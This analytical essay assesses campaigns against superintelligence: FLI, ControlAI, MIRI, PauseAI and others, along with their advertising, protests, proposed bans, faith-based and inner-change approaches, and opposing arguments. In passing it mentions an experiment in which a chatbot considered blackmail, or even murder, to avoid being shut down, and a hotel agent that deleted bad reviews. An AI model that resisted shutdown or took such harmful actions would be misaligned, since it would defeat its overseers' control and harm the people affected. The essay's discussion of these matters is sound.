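The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is probably the richest of the main campaign groups. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave it tokens worth more than $600 million at the time. FLI wants superintelligence prohibited until scientists agree it is safe and the public accepts it. It recruits well-known supporters from across politics to show officials that the demand is respectable, and it advertises to the general public. The conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck signed its 2025 statement, and Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* describes their inclusion as part of an attempt to appeal to President Trump's supporters.

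FLI's advertisements are milder than its statement. *'Protect what's human'* (Combs, 2026) describes two 60-second films from an $8 million campaign that FLI funded in February 2026. In one, a narrator asks whether children will grow up with the friends, teachers and first dates that shaped their parents. The other praises the hands that built America and ends with a call to regulate AI. A viewer who agrees with both films may want only age limits for chatbots, so FLI would still have to persuade her of its main demand.

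ControlAI, a British non-profit, starts with lawmakers. Under its plan, staff brief them one at a time about the risk of human extinction from AI and ask for their public support, while constituents also write to them (ControlAI, 2026). The plan is that once enough politicians understand the danger, governments would ban the development of superintelligence at home. They would then form a coalition to negotiate an international ban and enforce it with inspections and sanctions like those used for nuclear weapons. ControlAI had fewer than 15 staff when it began to expand from Britain to the United States, Canada and Germany.

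A small team can manage the first steps, but the last steps are much harder. Most of the leading AI developers are in the United States and China, so lawmakers in Britain and Canada could not stop them without persuading or pressuring those two governments.

ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, also rejects the slower pace that several company leaders called for in September 2026. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, he argues that slowing down "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat". That is too strong, because researchers could use the extra years to work on alignment and governments could use them to write laws. But it may be easier to persuade politicians who worry about China to support a ban aimed only at superintelligence. ControlAI has shared a draft bill with congressional offices in both parties that would let other AI development continue.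 The line between superintelligence and other AI would be hard to draw, since nobody knows in advance which model will cross it.

MIRI wants an international halt to dangerous advances in AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, proposes a treaty that would impose this halt but let people keep using current systems safely. MIRI's governance team studies how to verify a halt, for example by monitoring computer chips, and its communications team tries to build political will for it. MIRI (2025) expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025 and $8 million in 2026, including $3.2 million on outreach. A fundraiser at the end of 2025 raised just over $1.8 million and secured a matching grant of $1.6 million, well short of the $6 million target.

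MIRI also asks people to contact their representatives and to pledge that they will march in Washington if 100,000 others make the same pledge. The condition helps when people are each waiting for somebody else to object first, because nobody who signs risks marching with only a few others. The drawback is that there would be no march if, for example, only 60,000 people pledged.

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023, putting his job as a chief executive on hold. The group wants a pause in training the most powerful general AI systems until developers can guarantee their safety, and an international agency similar to the one that inspects nuclear sites. It relies on protest, and its members demonstrate outside companies and summits to push governments towards a treaty. PauseAI's *Communication strategy* rules out spreading rumours, because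 the group could lose credibility, and describes the race as humanity against AI rather than America against China.

The Seismic Foundation and the Alliance for Secure AI try to reach people whom the other groups may miss. Seismic's staff, who are marketing veterans, would start with concerns about jobs and children, and hope that the resulting safety laws will also help against larger dangers. The Alliance, an American non-profit led by the Republican strategist Brendan Steinhauser, wants safeguards on advanced AI. A Republican member of Congress may take a warning more seriously from a fellow Republican than from a research institute in Berkeley.

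### What it costs to reach people

Campaigners pay other people to speak for them because few people follow AI safety organisations. The Inquirer reports that by April 2026, the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel from 2025 and 2026 had just over 8,000 views in total. One paid collaboration with another YouTuber had 1.6 million, and an episode of the science programme SciShow that ControlAI sponsored had 1.8 million. FLI has funded 30 projects to produce similar content and planned to spend $100,000 a month on them. It spent more on its February advertisements than it would spend on these projects in six years at that rate.

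Presenters of sponsored videos may not share the sponsor's views. Hank Green, who made the sponsored SciShow video, said he leaned towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill us, although he took the other views seriously.

Other money goes into training. Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us* describes a camp of that name in Berkeley in July 2026, which MIRI partly funded. Nearly 60 creators could live there rent-free for the month if they each posted a video of at least 15 seconds every day. They could have made about 1,800 videos, but the rules allowed almost any subject, so the total would not show how much they covered AI risk.

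Creators also learn quickly what gets attention. Drew Spartz made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot considered blackmail to avoid being shut down, but few people watched it. He then changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video got 10 million views. A campaign that judges its videos by views alone will be tempted to choose the most frightening true detail, even if other details matter more.

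In October 2026, the Center for AI Safety announced a campaign called Team Human, in which creators with more than 300 million combined subscribers called for a global AI slowdown. That total counts people once for each creator they follow, and many subscribers won't have watched the videos. The number of signatures on the creators' shared statement, which the centre plans to deliver to legislators, will be a better guide to how many people responded.

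The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reached number seven on the New York Times non-fiction list in 2025, and its authors' interviews and appearances have had millions of views. Producing and promoting it cost far more than it earned. MIRI expected this, since it wanted the book to raise an alarm rather than money. The book's admirers included the actress Whoopi Goldberg, Bannon and Ben Bernanke, a former head of the Federal Reserve. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an online post for the book's first anniversary, add that Representative Brad Sherman held it up in Congress. (So8res is Nate Soares.)

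*The AI Doc*, a 2026 documentary, reached people who might not read a book about extinction. By April its trailer had 5.8 million views on YouTube, though that doesn't show how many people saw the film. Its makers direct viewers to a website where they can demand a say in decisions about AI. Shapira, who interviewed a producer and one of the film's subjects in *Tristan Harris and Ted Tremper are WAKING UP Humanity to AI Extinction!*, pointed out that many people agree with such warnings, call them food for thought and do nothing about them.

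Between December 2024 and January 2026, more than 30,000 people used ControlAI's online tools to send over 160,000 messages to lawmakers in Britain and the United States. If these were spread evenly over the 650 members of the House of Commons and the 535 members of Congress, each would have received about 135 messages, or roughly ten a month. A legislator's staff might notice ten messages a month on a subject that hardly anyone used to mention, but they probably give messages from an online tool less weight than personal letters.

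### MIRI's "Do not accept" advertisement

In November 2026, MIRI launched a campaign with an agency called Don't Panic that includes a short cinema film and outdoor advertisements in New York. The campaign compares the risks of AI to terms and conditions that companies have accepted on everyone's behalf.

On LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk, rcc (2026, *rcc's Shortform*) objected that the film claims superintelligence threatens everything we love but never explains why. Rcc argued that most viewers already think human extinction would be bad, so making them sad about it doesn't change their minds about AI. Rcc added that viewers may not know what superintelligence is, or may take the term in the looser sense the White House uses.

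Caleb Biddulph replied that many people respond better to an emotional appeal followed by arguments than to arguments alone. He thought viewers already distrusted AI companies and knew the idea of killer machines from *The Terminator*. Rcc answered that most people associate AI with bad customer-service chatbots, which makes the comparison with the film seem far-fetched. Another reader, Seth Herd, thought any advertising was better than none, because having no ads suggests that few people care.

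MIRI gives more of its case on the campaign's website, *Do not accept*. The "terms" there include that AI systems are already escaping control, that nobody understands how they work, that companies keep breaking their safety promises, and that "this will very likely kill everyone". The first support for that last term is the 2023 statement on extinction. A sceptical viewer could accept that the companies are careless and the experts are worried, and still wonder why an AI that escaped control would kill anybody. The hotel agent that deletes bad reviews would be a better start for them, because it shows how a machine can do harm without malice.

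Whether the omission matters depends on what MIRI wants from the film. People who sign on the website give an email address and can ask for updates, so MIRI can later invite them to do more. Someone who is already afraid of AI may need somewhere to sign more than an argument. rcc's objection is stronger if MIRI wants to change sceptics' minds, since a full article about AI's risks has changed people's views much more than a one-sentence warning.

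### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

More than 40 organisations are listed as signatories of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (March 2026). They include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and the Progressive Democrats of America. FLI, PauseAI, ControlAI, the Seismic Foundation and the Alliance for Secure AI also signed. MIRI's logo is not among those at the top of the declaration's website.

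The declaration could attract so many groups because it states broad priorities, such as "Keeping Humans In Charge" and "Accountability for AI companies". An actor may take the first to mean that a studio can't replace her with a digital copy, which was an issue in the 2023 strikes. A pastor may think of lonely people confiding in chatbots, and ControlAI may think of superintelligence. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people accept the same principle for different reasons without resolving their deeper disagreements.

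Groups can keep such an agreement most easily while none of them has to rank the reasons for it. If Congress were negotiating a law, a union might give up limits on superintelligence to protect its members' jobs, while ControlAI would prefer the opposite trade. The Inquirer notes that the AI safety movement's new allies don't necessarily share its most extreme fears. A politician would therefore be wrong to assume that all 40 signatories endorse a ban.

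The alliance is still valuable to the smaller campaign groups, because unions and churches have members in places where hardly anyone has heard of PauseAI. Some signatories are also trying to reach the public directly. In *Say No To Reckless AI* (2026), the petition group Ekō asks people to support similar principles and hopes to deliver a million signatures to lawmakers, regulators and technology executives.

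### Protests and radical groups

Few people have joined protests about AI risk. PauseAI held demonstrations in 13 countries on a single day in May 2024, but its largest protest by early 2026 drew about 300 people. In November 2026, about 150 people gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters to demand a treaty between the United States and China banning superintelligence, according to Enikos' *«Stop The AI Race»*. The organisers had announced rallies in about 20 cities.

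Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. Elbadil's *احتجاجات في نيويورك وسان فرانسيسكو تزامناً مع طرح أنثروبيك المالي الضخم* (2026) reports that about 30 people protested in New York and about three times as many in San Francisco, and that police arrested several of the New York protesters. The New York group wanted to freeze AI, end wars and abolish the federal immigration enforcement agency, so a passer-by could easily have missed the point about AI.

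In June 2025, Social Change Lab, the British organisation that later tested messages with a petition, said a successful movement needs shared grievances, a trigger event, leaders with a compelling story, resources and political opportunities (*Where is the AI safety movement?*, Waging Nonviolence). The lab thought that AI had not yet had a trigger event and that people's grievances were too scattered.

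By late 2026, campaigners had two possible triggers, the break-in at Hugging Face and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone within a decade. They also had money and sympathetic legislators, but the November crowds were still small. Either the lab's list omits something important or it is too early to tell, since Greta Thunberg's climate protest began with one person. Many people who are angry about AI may also prefer to oppose a data centre in their own town.

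Stop AI, a more radical group, has barricaded OpenAI. *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* argues that nobody can accurately model how a self-modifying system would affect the world over time, so nobody can prove that it would stay safe. It also argues that failures would eventually build up until they were lethal. But engineers can't prove that an aeroplane will never crash either, so the argument also depends on showing that AI's failures would be too severe to learn from.

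Sociologists call a radical group's influence on its more moderate allies the radical flank effect. Herbert Haines found that moderate civil rights organisations in the United States received more money as radical ones became prominent in the 1960s. Donors may have wanted to strengthen the moderates they could negotiate with, though support for civil rights was also growing for other reasons.

In experiments from 2022, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg had people read about a moderate group and a second group in the same movement. People supported the moderates more when the second group used radical tactics, apparently because the moderates looked reasonable by comparison. A radical agenda with ordinary tactics didn't have this effect. If the same is true of AI campaigns, Stop AI's barricades might make FLI look moderate, but MIRI's prediction that everyone will die would not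 do so by itself.

A similar pattern appeared after a real protest. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed the same people in Britain before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted the motorway around London in November 2022. Those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group. The researchers couldn't choose who heard about the blockade, so this is a correlation.

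Radical tactics can also reduce support for the movement that uses them, as Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found in 2020 when they had people read about protesters who blocked roads or damaged property. Both results could be true, since a moderate group could gain support by comparison with a radical one while the cause as a whole loses sympathy.

A moderate group can benefit from comparison with radicals only if people can tell them apart, and few people know the AI groups well enough to do that. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in 2026, Chris Lehane of OpenAI and other industry insiders blamed the rhetoric of "doomers", a word that covers both peaceful campaigners and violent individuals. The Inquirer reports that an online account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An attack like this could hurt MIRI by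 association, even though the group asks its supporters to write to politicians.

### Views, opinions and laws

Organisations usually report views, signatures and meetings because they are easy to count, but a group can produce many of these outputs without changing anyone's mind. It would need a control group to show that it changed opinion. To show that it changed policy, it would need to point to a government decision and give some reason to think the decision would have been different without the campaign.

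| Organisation | Output | Change of opinion | Change of policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLI | $8 million advertising campaign; 134,015 signatures on its 2025 statement | Not shown | Bills would ban superintelligence, but FLI's influence on them is unproven |
| PauseAI | Protests, with about 300 people at the largest by early 2026 | Not shown | Not shown |
| ControlAI | 160,000 messages sent; more than 400 lawmakers briefed | About half of the UK lawmakers it briefs support its campaign | Parliamentary debates and hearings, by its own account |
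| MIRI | A bestselling book; millions of views | Higher risk estimates in one self-selected audience; one congressman reportedly persuaded | Possible influence on that congressman's bill |
| Seismic Foundation | Surveys and message tests | Shown which messages people prefer, not whether they change minds | Not shown |
| Alliance for Secure AI | Support for the Pro-Human AI Declaration | Not shown | Not shown |

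ControlAI has the best record with politicians, but its success rate probably overstates how persuasive it is, because lawmakers who accept a meeting about extinction are likely to be more open to the idea than those who decline. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* claims more than 125 supporters in the British Parliament, or about 9 percent of the roughly 1,400 members of its two houses. Supporting the campaign doesn't oblige them to vote for a ban.

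ControlAI says its work led to two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament. On 8 September 2026, Alex Sobel, a British MP, introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and require the government to seek an international ban. Miotti calls it the first bill of its kind in the world. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports bills in both Britain and the United States. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law without the government's support.

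The clearest route from a campaign to an American bill is through one reader of MIRI's book, Representative Greg Casar. According to thezvi's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* convinced Casar of the danger. He and Senator Bernie Sanders announced their plan for a ban on 3 September, about a week after investigators published details of the Hugging Face break-in. The book may have explained the danger to Casar, and the break-in may then have given him an occasion to act. That would be a real achievement for MIRI, and one that counting the book's readers would not reveal.

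Events seem to have done more than advertising to interest other politicians and voters. Soares told a reporter that he used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention, but that about six members of Congress came to a September meeting he had planned with only one. According to thezvi, the Democratic pollster David Shor found that AI's importance to voters rose as much in one week that month as in the whole previous year, though it still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues.

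Sanders and Casar's bill would permanently ban superintelligence. It would also pause work on any system trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and safety rules, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress.

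Sponsors in both parties backed proposals much milder than the bans that FLI, ControlAI and MIRI want. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes the Frontier Act, which would require audits and let the government suspend development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", and the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to be able to shut their systems down.

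The House and Senate versions of the ban were still in committee in November. Unless they pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, their supporters will have to reintroduce them. Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the bill's original backers, wants her fellow Democrats to put a pause and a ban at the top of their agenda on the first day. Democrats will have majorities in both houses by then, but Trump could still veto the bill.

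## Groups that want a change of consciousness

Some people who worry about AI hope for a change in people themselves, which they often call a change of consciousness, because a president can veto a ban on superintelligence and a later Congress can repeal one. They think such a change would go deeper than a law and last longer. Feminists made a similar phrase famous in the late 1960s, but they wanted to change women's circumstances rather than women themselves.

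### Consciousness-raising in the women's movement

New York Radical Women, one of the first women's liberation groups in the United States, was planning a public protest when Ann Forer, a member, said they needed to raise their own consciousness first. She described how women hide their real selves to be attractive, for example by playing dumb or going without their glasses. Kathie Sarachild recalls in *Consciousness-Raising* that another member then suggested studying the scientific literature on differences between the sexes. The members decided instead to discuss their own lives, one topic at a time, and to test what they read against their experience.

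*The Personal Is Political* (Hanisch, 2006) republishes a 1969 memo that describes the sessions. A member would bring a question, such as whether the others would prefer a baby boy or a baby girl, or what happens to a relationship when the man earns more. Everyone answered from her own life, and then the group tried to generalise from the answers. Suppose six women each say they avoid mentioning their pay at home because it annoys their husbands. Each had thought this was peculiar to her own marriage, but now the group has to explain why it happens in all six, and who benefits.

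The sessions were supposed to produce a mass movement. In her November 1968 outline, *A Program for Feminist Consciousness-Raising*, Sarachild wanted every member to learn to start another group, and she wanted public actions that would challenge old ideas. In September of that year, the New York women had picketed the Miss America contest and thrown high heels and girdles into a "freedom trash can".

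Sarachild insisted that the purpose was not to make "internal changes" in women, except in the sense of knowing more. Hanisch thought therapy helps a woman adjust to bad conditions when she ought to change them, and wrote that "there are no personal solutions at this time". Sarachild's outline lists "self-cultivation" among the ways to avoid facing the truth. Both women would probably have seen a meditation retreat as an escape from politics.

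Many critics also thought the sessions were an escape. Library of America (2021) recounts that many staff at the Southern Conference Educational Fund, the civil rights organisation where Hanisch worked, dismissed consciousness-raising as "navel-gazing" and "personal therapy". Hanisch replied that women who discover a shared problem stop blaming themselves for it, and that only collective action can solve it. Her reply answers the charge that housework and sex are not political subjects, but it doesn't show that a group that understands its problem will act on it.

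In *The Tyranny of Structurelessness*, Freeman (1972) criticised the groups from inside the movement. She thought that groups without leaders or rules were good at getting women to talk, but that most of them failed when they tried to do something more specific. They also had leaders in practice, usually a circle of friends whom nobody had chosen or could remove. Cathy Levine replied in *The Tyranny of Tyranny* that small leaderless groups were a deliberate strategy for building a revolutionary movement.

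Some groups did go on to act. *A New Era of Consciousness Raising* (Freedman, 2013) quotes a participant who says that women who had shared their stories started building rape crisis centres and shelters. They might have done so anyway, because they already cared enough about women's oppression to spend their evenings discussing it. But events at least followed the order Sarachild had predicted, from shared experience to an explanation and then to action.

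A campaign against superintelligence would find this method hard to copy. Ten nurses who have lost shifts to new software can compare what happened to them, but nobody has experienced superintelligence. A discussion group on it would have to rely on books and experts, which the New York group refused to do.

### When people start to act

The sociologist Doug McAdam argued in a 1982 book on the American civil rights movement that a movement needs political opportunities and existing organisations, such as churches. He said it also needs "cognitive liberation", meaning that people come to see their situation as unjust and as something they can change together. People who see only the injustice may become bitter and not take part.

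This resembles the theory that a frightening message works only if people believe they can reduce the danger, but McAdam was writing about what people believe they can do as a group. His idea is plausible but hard to test, because researchers often learn what activists believe only after they have joined. Taking part in a successful protest could itself convince someone that protest works.

*Framing Processes and Social Movements* (Benford and Snow, 2000) reviews research on how organisers create such beliefs. It describes three tasks. Diagnostic framing identifies a problem and who is to blame, prognostic framing proposes a remedy, and motivational framing gives people a reason to take part. A campaign can succeed at one task and fail at another. Dutch farmers in one study blamed the European Union for their troubles but were angry with their own government, so a campaign against the EU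 would have had trouble using their anger.

MIRI's "Do not accept" campaign is good at conveying injustice. Even a person who knows nothing about alignment can resent companies for accepting AI's terms and conditions without asking her. The campaign also blames the companies and calls for an international halt as the remedy.

The campaign is weaker at persuading people that they can change anything, since it also warns them that AI will very likely kill everyone. Benford studied American activists against nuclear weapons in the 1980s and found that the more they stressed how severe and urgent the threat was, the less effective they felt. They kept going by telling one another that they had a duty to act whether or not they would succeed. Benford studied only one movement, and activists who already felt powerless may have been drawn to bleak language. Still, MIRI's conditional pledge to march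 in Washington seems better suited to the problem, because it offers people strength in numbers.

Benford and Snow also report that a movement's diagnosis tends to limit the remedies its members find reasonable. The peace groups disagreed bitterly about whether to blame the arms industry, capitalism, the two superpowers or a general decline in morality. People who worry about AI face a similar choice: those who blame a race between companies will want a law or a treaty, while those who blame greed, fear or a mistaken view of the world may think a law would treat only the symptoms.

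### Joanna Macy and the organisations

Joanna Macy, an American Buddhist scholar and activist who died in 2025, had the most influence on the second kind of campaigner. In the late 1970s she began running workshops for people who despaired over nuclear weapons and the environment. She believed that people numb themselves to the world's suffering because they fear it will overwhelm them, and that this numbness stops them from acting. In her workshops, which she called the Work That Reconnects, people first talk about what they are grateful for, then express their grief and anger in the company of others. Next they do exercises meant to make them feel part of a larger living world, and they finish by planning what to do.

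Macy described a "shift in consciousness" as one of three parts of the change she wanted. The other two were direct resistance to damage, such as blockades and lawsuits, and new institutions to replace the old ones. She thought the new institutions would not last without a change in values, but she did not claim that such a change would be enough. Her main books are about nuclear war and ecological collapse. A network of facilitators still runs her workshops. Research on the workshops consists mostly of interviews with people who chose to attend, so it can't show whether they acted differently afterwards.

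Very few organisations seem to run programmes of inner change because of AI. The clearest example is the Monastic Academy, a Buddhist monastery in Vermont, which Annie Lowrey described in The Atlantic in 2023. Its founder, Soryu Forall, warned its roughly two dozen residents that AI could destroy humanity. He hoped to bring more people to Buddhist practice and to influence technologists, and he wondered whether monks could eventually put the Buddha's insight into AI. A handful of residents could make a difference if they became safety researchers, but a monastery of that size will not change the public.

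The Inner Development Goals, a non-profit initiative that began in Sweden in 2021, have a wider reach and a weaker connection to AI. The founders wanted to help people achieve the United Nations' goals for sustainable development, which do not mention superintelligence. They drew up a list of 23 skills and qualities, including humility, empathy and long-term thinking, and companies and local groups use the list in training.

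### Pope Leo XIV's encyclical

The Catholic Church, which has about 1.4 billion members, is the largest organisation to ask people to change in response to AI. Pope Leo XIV published *Magnifica Humanitas*, his first encyclical (a formal letter on Catholic teaching), on 25 May 2026. Sisters of Mercy's *Pope Leo's 'Magnifica humanitas'* summarises his position that technology is not "inherently evil" but is never neutral, because it "takes on the characteristics of those who devise, finance ...". He asks people to "remain human" and to take shared responsibility for the common good.

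That sentence about technology nearly sums up the argument for inner change, since it implies that better people would make better machines. But Leo includes those who regulate technology, so he isn't relying on conversion alone. The day after he signed the letter, he set up a commission on AI that brings together seven Vatican bodies, according to a commentary also called *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026). The commentary is wrong to call the Church the first major institution to offer ethical guidance for the AI era, because UNESCO adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021.

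The nearest thing to a programme is a pastoral proposal that the Vatican's Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development has made available alongside the encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*. On the department's page about the encyclical, Leo invites everybody to listen to one another and to be "artisans of hope". A parish could spend an evening on either request, but neither is specific enough to help a Catholic engineer decide whether to resign or a Catholic voter decide which bill to support.

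Leo has at least reached some of the people who build AI. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, attended the presentation of the letter at the Vatican, according to Wikipedia's article *Magnifica Humanitas*. His attendance is evidence of interest, but it doesn't show that Anthropic has changed what it does.

### Individual writers

Other people argue for inner change in books and essays without organising anyone. In *Technology and the Virtues* (2016), the philosopher Shannon Vallor drew on Aristotle, Confucius and Buddhism to argue that people need to cultivate virtues such as humility and self-control to live well with new technology. She wants schools and professions to help, but she doubts that superintelligence is the danger to worry about, so she is not a straightforward supporter of the campaigns.

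The psychiatrist Iain McGilchrist wants a change in how people see reality. He argues that the two halves of the brain pay attention to the world differently, and that modern societies have come to favour the left half's way, which breaks things into parts to use them. He sees AI as a product of this habit, and thinks even a well-regulated AI industry would still treat the world as a collection of resources. Many neuroscientists think he overstates the evidence about the brain. If they are right, his criticism of modern values could still be correct, but it would need other support.

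A popular essayist may influence more people than a monastery. It is hard to tell, because readers of an essay about consciousness don't have to do anything a researcher could count.

### From inner change to safer AI

These people disagree about God, the brain and the right form of meditation, but most of them need an argument something like this:

1. People are developing AI dangerously because they are too greedy, fearful or competitive.
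2. Spiritual practice or moral education can make people less so.
3. It can change enough builders and voters before anybody creates superintelligence.
4. People who have changed will make different choices, such as delaying a model or voting for someone who would regulate it.
5. Those choices will lead to safe AI.

The claim about people's motives is partly true, but it puts too little weight on their circumstances. A generous, calm executive who would welcome a pause might still keep developing AI because she expects a worse company to take the lead if she stops.

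This makes the step from changed people to safe AI the weakest in the argument. In late 1944, the physicist Joseph Rotblat left the American project to build an atomic bomb after learning that Germany had given up on building one. He had the change of heart that the argument depends on and acted on it, but his colleagues continued without him and tested the bomb the following July.

Competition can defeat even a very successful programme. Suppose ten equally large companies develop AI, and a retreat transforms the heads of nine of them. They now test their models so thoroughly that their computing power only doubles each year, while the tenth company's quadruples. If each company starts with one unit, the tenth will have more than the other nine combined after t years, where:

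9 × 2ᵗ = 4ᵗ, so t = log₂ 9 ≈ 3.2 years

If there were a hundred companies and the retreat transformed the heads of 99, the last one would need only about 6.6 years. Investors would make this worse by moving their money to the company that grows fastest, and boards might replace the nine careful executives long before then. (The growth rates are invented. If customers preferred safer products, the careful companies might grow faster, and the argument would be much stronger.)

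Supporters could reply that a three-year delay is valuable because it gives researchers time to work on alignment. They could also try to change voters, who can elect a government that binds the tenth company too. This is a better plan, but the law would then restrain the company, and inner change would matter only if it got the law passed. An ordinary campaign might do that sooner, since voters don't have to become less competitive to support safety standards, and most Americans already support them.

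Inner change may matter more where no law applies, such as between the United States and China. A treaty on superintelligence would need leaders who fear each other less. Only a few people would have to change, and each of them could stop their country's companies from building it. Ronald Reagan's missile treaty with the Soviet Union is an encouraging precedent, although it included inspections, so neither side had to rely on the other's good character.

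Good character doesn't solve the technical problem either. The hotel agent would have deleted the bad reviews however good a person its manager was. A wiser developer might be more willing to wait to build a system until she knew how to control it, but someone would still have to find out how.

Some people hope that AI will learn goodness directly from humans, because models learn from what people write, and kinder people would write kinder things. But developers have already collected an enormous amount of text written before any such change, and they train models further to behave as the company wants. A few years of kinder writing would make little difference to how models behave.

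### Whether these programmes change what people do

There appears to be no evidence that a contemplative or religious programme has changed a decision about building or regulating advanced AI. Researchers have studied whether such programmes change other behaviour, mostly in small groups.

In a 2013 experiment, Paul Condon and colleagues gave some people eight weeks of meditation classes and put others on a waiting list. Later, each participant took the last free chair in a waiting room, and an actor came in on crutches, pretending to be in pain. Half of the meditators gave up their seats, compared with 16 percent of the others. Only 39 people took part, so a few unusually polite ones could account for much of the difference.

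A 2018 review by Ute Kreplin and colleagues, which combined the results of randomised trials, was less encouraging. Meditation seemed to make people somewhat more compassionate, but it didn't reduce aggression or prejudice. The gain in compassion appeared only in trials that compared meditation with doing nothing, and in trials where the teacher had co-written the study. People may give kinder answers simply because they have spent weeks with a teacher who hopes for good results.

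Meditation can even weaken a useful motive such as guilt. Andrew Hafenbrack and colleagues found in 2022 that people who remembered wronging someone, then did a short breathing exercise, felt less guilty and were less inclined to make amends. An AI researcher who feels uneasy about her work might therefore meditate and go back to it feeling better. A meditation focused on kindness to others led to more amends than the breathing exercise did.

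Results from small classes may not hold in larger programmes. MYRIAD, a British trial that reported in 2022, involved more than 8,000 pupils at 85 schools. Ordinary teachers at about half the schools learned to give mindfulness lessons, and the pupils there ended up with no better mental health than those at the other schools. Many who took the lessons hardly practised at home. The trial didn't measure compassion or political choices, but it gives reason to doubt plans to change a whole public through short courses.

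Supporters of Transcendental Meditation have claimed that enough people meditating together can calm a city. About 4,000 of them gathered in Washington in the summer of 1993, and supporters later reported that violent crime had been as much as 23 percent lower than their own statistical model predicted. A flaw in the model could have produced that result. There is also no known way for a person's meditation to affect a stranger across town.

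Television provides better evidence that values can be changed at scale. In 1979, Sandra Ball-Rokeach and colleagues arranged for stations in one part of Washington state, but not in a similar city nearby, to broadcast a half-hour programme that encouraged viewers to think about how much they valued equality and the environment. Some weeks later, the researchers mailed appeals for money to people in both places, and those who had watched without interruption gave more to related causes. These viewers may already have been more interested in those causes, and a small donation doesn't show that someone's life has changed. Still, the programme apparently affected what some people did weeks later, which none of the experiments on AI warnings has shown.

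Chade-Meng Tan, an engineer at Google, started a course in mindfulness and emotional intelligence there in 2007, hoping it would contribute to world peace. Thousands of employees have since taken it. The course may have made Google's engineers kinder or more careful than they would otherwise have been, but the company still became one of the main competitors in the race to build advanced AI.

The closest precedent for Leo's letter is Pope Francis's 2015 encyclical on the environment, *Laudato Si'*. Nan Li and colleagues surveyed Americans shortly before and after it appeared. People who had heard of the encyclical were not more concerned about climate change overall. Awareness of it was associated with more concern among liberals and less among conservatives. Conservative Catholics who had heard of it also gave the pope less credibility on the subject. The survey can't prove that the encyclical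 caused these differences, but it gives little reason to expect a papal letter to unite the public over AI.

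## Opposing messages and party division

The campaigns compete with people, including the president, who think that slowing AI down would lead to more deaths, help China or protect a few large companies. Some of these people have more money to spend on politics than most campaign groups.

### What a delay would cost

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who has invested heavily in AI, put the optimists' case bluntly in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He wrote that slowing AI down will cost lives, and that preventing an AI that would have saved people is "a form of murder". Dario Amodei of Anthropic made a more careful case a year later in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He thought AI might let biologists make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, and hoped it would help poor countries catch up with rich ones.

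The promise about incomes is the weaker of the two, because AI could make a country richer while a nurse who loses her shifts gets poorer. The promise about cures deserves a proper answer. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, very generously, that advanced AI would prevent all these deaths and that a pause would delay it by a year. The pause would then cost 60 million lives. But if it also lowered the probability of human extinction by p, it would save an average of 8 billion × p lives, so the gains and losses would be equal when:

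p = 60 million / 8 billion = 0.75%

Someone who thinks a year of safety research would lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point should therefore want the pause, even if they care about cures as much as Andreessen does. Andreessen could reply that the risk is close to zero or that a pause wouldn't reduce it, so most of the disagreement is about the danger rather than the value of cures.

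How many cures a ban would block also depends on what kind of AI they require. The Future of Life Institute and ControlAI would ban only superintelligence, so work on narrower medical systems could continue. If curing most diseases required superintelligence, their ban would block far more cures.

### Losing to China

Trump says the United States must not lose a technological race with China. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave a fuller argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He took the alignment problem seriously, but he expected superintelligence to give whoever had it an overwhelming military advantage. He also argued that a comfortable American lead would give developers time to be careful. They could work on safety for a year if the country were two years ahead, but could hardly pause if its lead were only two months.

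This is a good objection to a pause in America alone, which would use up the country's lead over China. It is much weaker against the treaty that MIRI wants, under which both countries would stop and inspectors would check that they had. The argument also assumes that somebody would use the lead to work on safety, but a company that is well ahead of China may still be racing another company in San Francisco.

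Trump claimed in September that President Xi Jinping had said China would do nothing to stand in the way of AI. NDTV's *"SICK Conspiracy": Trump Rejects "Hoax" Warnings AI Could End Humanity* reports that a day earlier, China's minister of state security had called AI a danger to national security. The minister was mainly worried about what foreign powers might do with AI, so his warning is poor evidence that China would sign a treaty. But Chinese leaders evidently see dangers as well as benefits.

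### A hoax, a sales pitch or a bid for favourable rules

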